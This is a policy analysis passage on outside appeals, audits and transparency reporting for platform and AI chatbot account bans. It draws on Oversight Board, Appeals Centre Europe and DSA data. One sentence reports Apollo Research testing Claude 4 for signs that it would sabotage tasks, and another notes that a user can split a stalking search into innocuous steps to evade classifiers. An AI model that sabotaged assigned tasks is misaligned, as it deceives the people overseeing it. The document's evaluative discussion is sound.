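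Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice on expanding Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts. By September 2026, Meta was testing the system in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checkers. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Board urged Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside Community Notes. Meta can still follow this non-binding advice.

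The Board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like", but says that it can ask Meta questions nobody else can, and that exposing a problem sometimes leads to a fix even after Meta has refused one. The cross-check opinion supports this, since the public learned how the programme worked even though Meta rejected several of the recommendations.

Funding is a more serious weakness. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the Board. The following month, Meta added $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*.

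### What Appeals Centre Europe decides

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's dispute bodies, reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 fell within its scope, and it made more than 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average.

When the Centre saw the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% for posts that platforms had removed and 63% for posts they had left up. The table shows the results for eight policy areas, with the number of cases in brackets.

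| Policy area | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65% (100) | 0% (19) |
| Dangerous organisations and individuals | 61% (36) | 43% (21) |
| Violence and crime | 60% (20) | 75% (183) |
| Fraud and scams | 58% (33) | 80% (45) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 48% (229) | 61% (18) |
| Hate speech | 45% (77) | 70% (1,433) |
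| Harassment and bullying | 43% (40) | 37% (79) |
| Misinformation | 0% (12) | 31% (310) |

Many of these groups are small, but it is still useful to see whether platforms removed too much or too little. In disputes over restricted goods, the Centre often found that platforms had removed too much and never found that they had left up too much. In hate speech disputes, it mostly found that they had left up too much. A single overturn rate would hide this difference. The Centre doesn't report privacy as a separate category, so little can be learned about doxing from its figures.

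### Winning without a review

The Centre reviewed the content in 28% of its decisions. In the other 72%, the platform didn't supply the content within 30 days, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these defaults as losses for the platforms would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, even though the Centre didn't check whether the platforms' original decisions in those cases were wrong.

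The Appeals Centre Europe was least able to review disputes about account suspensions. More than 5,000 of these fell within its scope, but by the end of March it had received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those decisions. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. According to the Centre, platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the short description on the user's profile.

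Part of the problem may be that the Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules. Most of the suspended users had supposedly violated rules about accounts rather than about particular posts. If a platform suspects that someone runs a network of fake accounts, its evidence may be login records and shared devices, and no single post would settle the case.

A default decision also does little for the user, because the platform can ignore it and leave the account closed. Platforms ignore many reviewed decisions too. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech obtained more than 1,000 decisions from the Centre, but the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. It has had some successes. For example, TikTok told the Centre that it had implemented a decision in favour of a Romanian user whose account had been suspended for hate speech.

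### Why these cases are not a random sample

The Centre says platforms do a poor job of telling users that dispute bodies exist. It excludes disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation and child sexual abuse material, so it would have turned away many of the banned users who complained to the Oversight Board in 2026.

Platforms then influence the sample by deciding which content to send the Centre. If posts from recent, well-documented cases are easiest to find, the Centre sees few from older or poorly documented ones.

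Campaigners also affect the average rate at which platforms lose. Three campaign groups account for more than a third of the decisions in which the Centre reviewed content, and platforms lost 68% of the cases these groups brought. The groups look for posts they believe break the rules, partly to build evidence of wider failures. That is a legitimate use of the law, but it makes the average a poor estimate of how often platforms make the wrong decision about hate speech.

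The Centre's overall overturn rate depends partly on which kinds of disputes it reviews. Account suspensions made up 44% of the disputes within its scope but only about 5% of those it reviewed. If it had reviewed each kind in proportion to its share of disputes within scope, and the overturn rate for each kind had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 49% instead of 59%.

Comparable figures from other dispute bodies would help show which patterns come from the platforms and which from the Centre's own methods. The Centre belongs to a network of these bodies that is working with platforms, regulators and the European Commission on common standards. Those standards should require each body to report default decisions separately.

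### Can chatbot users go to these bodies?

No AI developer is publicly known to have agreed to review by the Oversight Board. The Board hoped from the start that companies other than Meta would join, but none has. In December 2025, Carozza described the Board's talks with other technology companies as "really preliminary" in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*. Engadget later reported that some AI companies had privately expressed interest, but that Meta had not approved the necessary changes to the Board's legal documents.

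Meta has a commercial reason to hesitate, because the Board has received confidential briefings about Meta's systems for years and would now be advising its competitors. Those competitors could worry, in turn, that Meta pays for the Board. Platformer reported that one option in the negotiations was for the Board's trust to create a new entity that would do similar work for other platforms. Of the known plans, this is the closest to a shared appeals body, but the new entity would need money from someone other than Meta to be credible.

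The DSA's dispute rules cover only services that spread users' information to the public, so they probably apply to a gallery where people publish AI-made videos or custom chatbots, but not to a private chat. Chats that users share through a link are harder to classify. It is also unclear how the rules apply if a developer closes an account over a private chat and the user loses chatbots they had published.

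Appeals Centre Europe handles AI-generated posts on social media but doesn't cover any chatbot. One case involved a TikTok video in which someone had altered a newsreader's speech about the war in Ukraine. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but TikTok had not removed it by mid-April 2026.

### Proposals for AI developers

Members of the Oversight Board have made much of the public argument for outside review, and they have an interest in widening the Board's role. The Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* objects that Anthropic's constitution gives users no rights and provides no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. The Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*, an open letter from October 2026, made the argument to AI developers.

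Yoshino and Lemos give the most detailed design for an outside body. It would have irrevocable funding, members whom the company can't remove without cause, and standards that the company can't change for convenience. It would publish its reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly to its rulings and advice. They criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of the company's directors, because its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve only one-year terms. The trust also has a different job, since it helps choose who runs Anthropic and doesn't hear from banned users.

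Other proposals mostly address risks to society rather than mistakes that affect individual users. Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, considers how such a board could reduce the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2026 Just Security published a proposal for several layers of scrutiny, including independent boards, academic laboratories and councils of users. Lawfare has discussed a possible US regulator to evaluate AI models, based on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA also arbitrates disputes between brokers and their customers, so a similar AI regulator could be designed to hear appeals as well.

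### Private chats and secret evidence

An outside reviewer usually has to read the conversation that led to a ban. The Oversight Board's *Data Policy* explains that when someone appeals to the board, Meta sends it the disputed post and information about where the post appeared. A chatbot user could similarly agree to share a conversation as part of an appeal. The user may be reluctant if the conversation mentions their health or marriage, so they should be able to limit what the reviewer sees. The developer would then need a chance to object that the missing part matters.

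The user's consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in the conversation. If a tenant appeals against a ban for tracking a landlord, the file may contain the landlord's address and the children's timetable. The developer can usually hide such details, because the reviewer needs to know that the tenant asked for an address but not what the address was.

Chatbot users have one advantage over people who go to Appeals Centre Europe, because they can supply the conversation themselves if they have saved it. The developer then only has to confirm that nobody has altered it. This would make it harder for a developer to block a review by sending nothing, but it wouldn't help with bans based on location, payment cards or links to other accounts, where the developer holds all the evidence.

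Developers may need to keep some of that evidence from the user, but an outside reviewer can see it without publishing it. The Oversight Board already does this, as with the number of removals in the Colombian cartoon case. The user could receive a short explanation, and the reviewer would check whether the evidence supported it.

### Volume and cost

About 356,000 appeals to Anthropic in the first half of 2026 did not result in an overturned ban. If Anthropic rejected them all and 1% of those users went to an outside body, that body would receive about 7,100 cases a year at that rate. That is more than twice as many as Appeals Centre Europe decided after seeing the content, and over 100 times as many as the Oversight Board decided in 2024.

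At two hours per case, eight or nine full-time reviewers could still handle this number. If 10% of rejected users applied, the body would need more than 80 reviewers. It could limit its caseload by requiring people to finish the internal appeal first and by grouping cases that involve the same classifier or rule. A decision after 65 days would be too slow for someone who needs the account for work, so the body should hear cases from business accounts and people with urgent needs first.

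Charging users a large fee would keep out many innocent people, especially those with free accounts. The DSA's approach is better, since users pay little or nothing and a platform that loses must pay the dispute body's fees. AI developers could pay a fee for each case, which would make careless bans more expensive, plus an annual contribution based on their size. The contribution would keep the body running when cases are few and make it less dependent on any one company. A developer shouldn't be able to lower its bill by withholding evidence, so it should pay at least as much for a default decision as for a reviewed one.

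### Rulings or advice?

Rulings on individual cases work well for account bans because the user wants the account back, the developer can restore it, and an outsider can check whether it did. The developer must agree in advance to follow the rulings, as Meta does with the Oversight Board. Otherwise users may win their appeals and remain locked out, as many do after going to Appeals Centre Europe.

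Blocked answers need a different kind of review, because a ruling would come too late for the user and the same faulty filter may have blocked thousands of other people. A body that advises on policy could test a sample of blocked requests and recommend a narrower rule. It could also consider the interests of people who have no decision to appeal, such as a landlord whose personal details a chatbot might reveal.

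However, a purely advisory body would have trouble finding such problems because it hears no cases and depends on the company to tell it what is going wrong. The Oversight Board learned about the Colombian image bank because a single user appealed over a cartoon. Meta later set up a team to manage these banks and a system for detecting sudden clusters of mistakes.

AI developers could share a dispute body that makes binding decisions on bans and passes recurring problems to a smaller policy panel. Developers could still reject the panel's advice, which is reasonable when a change could weaken protection against serious misuse, but they would have to give reasons by a deadline. The panel should also state in advance what evidence would show that a developer had carried out a recommendation. It should judge that evidence itself, given Meta's habit of marking its own work complete.

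## Audits and public reporting

The Oversight Board and the EU's dispute bodies can correct only decisions that someone challenges. An audit can also find wrong decisions that nobody contested and violations that nobody noticed, because it starts from the company's records rather than complaints.

### Checking a random sample

An auditor could check a chatbot developer's enforcement in four steps:

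1. Draw cases at random, both from the accounts and conversations that the developer acted against and from those it left alone, and mix the two groups together.
2. Give each case to two independent reviewers. They see the rule and the evidence but not the developer's decision, because people tend to agree with a decision they already know about.
3. Ask a third reviewer to settle disagreements, and record how often the first two disagreed.
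4. Compare the results with the developer's decisions and publish the error rates for each rule, language and detection method, with a range of uncertainty.

For bans, the reviewers should decide separately whether the user broke a rule and whether the violation justified losing the account.

Suppose the reviewers find that 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen bans were wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but another sample would give a slightly different number. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the likely range:

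(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of wrong bans in the sample (0.02), *n* is the sample size (1,000), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 1.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so this would mean roughly 150,000 to 350,000 people or organisations wrongly lost an account, if each had only one.

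The example is invented, but it shows how much a small audit could add to Anthropic's appeal figures, which are consistent with error rates anywhere from 0.4% to more than 10%. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every ban in the sample, the work would take 1,000 hours, or about seven months for one person. A developer with far fewer bans would need almost as large a sample, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many cases the reviewers read.

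The range allows for chance in sampling but not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly rejected 1% of the justified bans, that alone would account for about ten of the 20. The auditor can test for this by mixing in cases whose correct answer is already known.

An average error rate can also hide a serious problem in one group of bans. Suppose 95% of a developer's bans are for running fake accounts, and 1% of those are wrong. The other 5% are for what people wrote, and 20% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is still about 2%. A random sample of 1,000 bans would include only about 50 for what people wrote, and perhaps none in a less common language. The auditor should draw a separate sample for each important group, then weight each group's result by its share of all bans to get the overall rate.

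### Looking for missed violations

Missed violations are harder to find because they are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations break the rule on doxing and the developer catches 90 of them. The other ten are among almost a million untouched conversations. An auditor who reads 1,000 of these at random has about a 99% chance of finding none. The auditor could then conclude only that missed violations probably make up less than 0.3% of untouched conversations, so there could still be up to about 3,000 of them.

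A targeted sample would find more missed violations. If the developer's classifier flags conversations that score above 0.9 out of 1, the auditor could read those that score between 0.5 and 0.9. There might be 2,000 of them, containing six of the ten missed violations. The auditor couldn't use six in 2,000 as the rate for all conversations, because this sample includes only those with relatively high scores.

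This method finds only near misses. If someone splits a search for an ex-partner into harmless-looking steps, each step may score close to zero. An auditor could find such cases by using a different model to select conversations, following up reports from victims, or sending the system test requests that break the rules in known ways. A small random sample is still worth keeping because it can reveal a common type of violation that nobody thought to look for.

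### EU audits of large platforms

The DSA requires very large platforms to undergo annual audits of how they meet their legal duties, including the duties to explain decisions and handle complaints. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to set out how it will respond.

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the platform. The DSA bars auditors from selling the platform related services in the year before and the year after an audit, which reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

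A good audit opinion also doesn't show how often a platform makes mistakes, since a platform could meet every formal requirement for a complaints system and still wrongly close many accounts. But the DSA requires platforms to handle complaints diligently and without arbitrariness, so an auditor could test that duty by judging a sample of complaints again. The sample would need to include decisions under the platform's own rules, which made up 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Two years Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*.

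Outside researchers can check some of the platforms' figures because platforms must send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. Platforms also publish totals in regular reports, which have followed a common template since the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* says it is now possible to "easily compare" the volume of decisions across platforms.

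Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, tested this on eight platforms and 630 million statements of reasons. The table gives two counts of the actions each platform took on its own initiative under its own rules, one from the database and one from the platform's report. It also gives the precision (the share of flags that were correct) and recall (the share of violations that the software caught) that each platform reported for its automated moderation.

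| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 98% | 94% |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 96% | 93% |
| YouTube, without adverts | 0.17 million | 30.0 million | 86% | 0.15% |
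| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million | 94% | 95% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million | 98% | 87% |
| X | None | 20.9 million | 99.8% | 99% |

YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it sent to the database, though the two totals should match. X sent the database almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period. It also marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible because X usually made them on the day the content appeared. Yet X's own report was among the best of the eight. The researchers suspect that separate teams at X handle the report and the database submissions.

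The figures for recall are even harder to interpret because they depend on how thoroughly each company looks for violations it missed. A platform that checks only posts that users reported could report much higher recall than one that samples all content. YouTube's figure would mean that its software missed more than 600 violations for each one it caught, but this may reflect a harder test rather than worse software.

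Platforms must also report accuracy, but accuracy doesn't show what share of violations their software misses. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, after rounding, even though its software missed almost half the violations. YouTube reported 98.9%, and both figures are possible because violations are rare.

Very large platforms must report these measures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Most of these reports therefore don't show whether the software works worse in, for example, Hungarian than in English.

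These platforms were already subject to annual audits, yet Trujillo and colleagues found that many problems earlier researchers had identified were still unresolved. An auditor could catch most of the mismatched totals by comparing two spreadsheets, but would need access to the platform's internal records to learn which total is right.

### What AI developers report in the EU

In the overview of its EU report for May to December 2025, Anthropic says it detects violations with classifiers built from Claude models, and that several classifiers can monitor the same conversation for different harms. It says it also takes reports from users, acts against accounts, and has its search provider block web addresses that host illegal or prohibited material. The figures are in separate templates. Anthropic says the format is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai.

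That complaint is reasonable, because the EU designed the template for content that users post. A template for chatbots would need separate counts of blocked answers, warnings and bans, as well as the number of conversations the developer's systems checked.

OpenAI covered more in its report for 2025, including ordinary ChatGPT conversations, custom chatbots, its developer forum and the Sora video tool. OpenAI breaks down its EU figures by type of violation, detection method and penalty, and says it received no orders from EU member states that year to remove content or hand over information. Its figures on outside reports use the category chosen by the person reporting, even when OpenAI found a different violation, so the number of reports labelled as privacy violations doesn't show how many privacy violations OpenAI confirmed.

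The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the required contents of transparency reports. OpenAI's 2024 report has a section on accuracy and "possible rate of error", but OpenAI gave no error rate for bans there. It said that experts regularly check its human reviewers' work, and that a new moderation model had scored 42% better on an internal test, with gains in 98% of the languages tested. A 42% improvement doesn't show how often the model is wrong, because the starting score could have been good or bad.

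Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules. Its first audit may be a year or more away. The DSA requires very large platforms to report accuracy figures for each language, but this requirement may not cover ChatGPT because the Commission designated it as a search engine. An audit limited to search would examine less of ChatGPT than OpenAI already reports on.

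Anthropic says its EU audience in the six months to October 2025 was well below the 45 million users that trigger an audit. A company below that threshold can still ban millions of accounts worldwide.

### How developers score on transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on whether they published 100 kinds of information. Five concerned usage policies: who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the developer enforces the rules, enforcement statistics, and differences between regions.

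The developers averaged 69% on these five, compared with about 41% on the whole index. Only Anthropic scored 100%. Google and Amazon scored 80%, OpenAI and xAI 60%, and Meta 40%. Microsoft declined to take part.

These scores make enforcement look more open than it is. All 13 developers got the two points for saying who may use their models and for what, so none could score below 40%. Meta scored 40%, so it got no points for its enforcement process, statistics or regional differences. This may be partly because the index assessed Llama 4, which people can download and run themselves.

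A developer gets the point for statistics by publishing them, whether or not they show that enforcement works well. Wan and colleagues also dropped their earlier questions about whether developers explain their decisions and allow appeals. They had good reasons to update the list, but the index no longer shows which developers let users contest a ban.

Developers have also become less willing to help. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit information in 2025, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not, and the researchers gathered its information themselves.

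The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also notes that Anthropic publishes some enforcement figures and detailed reports on people who tried to misuse Claude. Those reports can help other companies recognise similar attempts, but they describe cases Anthropic caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

### The Board's list for reporting bans

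In its June 2026 ruling on a banned Instagram account, the Oversight Board listed what platforms should publish about the accounts they disable. The table compares that list with what Anthropic and OpenAI are known to publish.

| What the Board asked for | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total accounts banned | Yes, worldwide every half-year | No worldwide total on its main transparency page, but EU figures on penalties |
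| Bans by route: one violation or repeated ones | No | No |
| The rule behind each single-violation ban | No | EU figures by type of violation, but not by route |
| Bans after a government request | No, only requests for user data | No, only requests for user data |
| Banned accounts also referred to the police, by rule | No, only child safety reports | A quarterly total of police referrals, and child safety reports |
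| Breakdown by region and language | No, apart from a separate EU report | No, apart from a separate EU report |

No comparable figures are known for the AI products of Google, Microsoft, Meta or SpaceXSI.

Anthropic publishes one total for all bans, so readers can't tell how many of the 11.4 million were related to harmful use or how many followed a single violation.

Requests for user data are a poor guide to government influence over bans. Police may ask for records about someone whose account stays open, and an official who wants a critic banned may not ask for any data. OpenAI received 224 requests for data other than conversation content in the second half of 2025 and 620 in the first half of 2026, but this increase doesn't show that governments influenced more bans.

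The Board's list surprisingly omits any measure of how many bans were wrong. A developer could publish every figure on the list and outsiders still wouldn't know whether one ban in a thousand was a mistake or one in five. The Board had asked Meta years earlier to check samples of its automated removals, and the list should include the same check for bans. Developers should also publish the results of appeals and the error rate from an audit of randomly sampled bans.

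### What outside evaluators examine

AI developers already let some outsiders test their models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists several who examined Claude 4. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, looked for signs that the model would sabotage tasks, and a US nuclear security agency assessed whether it could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Government AI institutes in the United States and Britain also tested it before release. These testers examined what the model might do, not whether Anthropic banned the right people.

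Anthropic's own tests related more directly to the usage policy. The company sent Claude Opus 4 requests that broke the policy and found that 98.76% of the responses were harmless when its extra safeguards were on. This is useful evidence about missed violations in the model's responses. But Anthropic chose the requests, and real users may phrase theirs in ways its testers didn't think of. The tests also didn't measure wrongful bans.

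As of late 2026, no outside evaluator is publicly known to have checked a random sample of any AI developer's bans. Developers may see enforcement as routine customer service, less urgent than the risk of a model helping someone build a weapon. But evaluators who already work inside these companies have some of the access an audit of bans would need, so adding one would be easier than starting from nothing.

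### Reading private conversations

The EU database that Trujillo and colleagues used contains no personal information and doesn't link to particular posts. That protects users. Researchers can still find totals that don't match, but they can't identify a wrong decision, because judging a ban over something a person wrote requires reading it.

Audits are most intrusive when they review conversations that led to no enforcement. A banned user may benefit from a second look at the case, but someone who asked a chatbot about a divorce or an illness, and gave no sign of breaking a rule, gains nothing directly from a stranger reading the conversation.

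Developers can reduce the intrusion by hiding names and addresses, as they could in an outside appeal, but details about someone's job and family may still identify them. The auditor should therefore read the conversation on a secure computer that doesn't allow copying, and see only the relevant part at first. If the auditor needs more, the system can record the request and the reason. Published results should combine any groups so small that a reader could work out who was in them.

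To find missed violations, a model could search a large sample of conversations and pass only the suspicious ones to human reviewers. This would greatly reduce how much people read, but the model should not be the developer's own classifier. Asking users for permission first would bias the sample, even though it seems fairer, because people who use a chatbot to stalk someone are unlikely to agree.

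Test accounts avoid the problem because they involve no real users' conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a small test of this kind. In September 2025, researchers used an account registered to a 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful ChatGPT responses. OpenAI answered one report within two weeks, without saying which one. All the reports came from one account, so the result doesn't reliably estimate the response rate for all users, but it gave OpenAI good reason to check whether reports were getting lost.

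Researchers could test filters and bans in the same way, by sending requests after experts have agreed on how each one should be handled. Some of those requests would have to break the usage policy, so the researchers could lose their accounts or face legal action. Developers can remove that risk by promising in writing not to punish research done in good faith.
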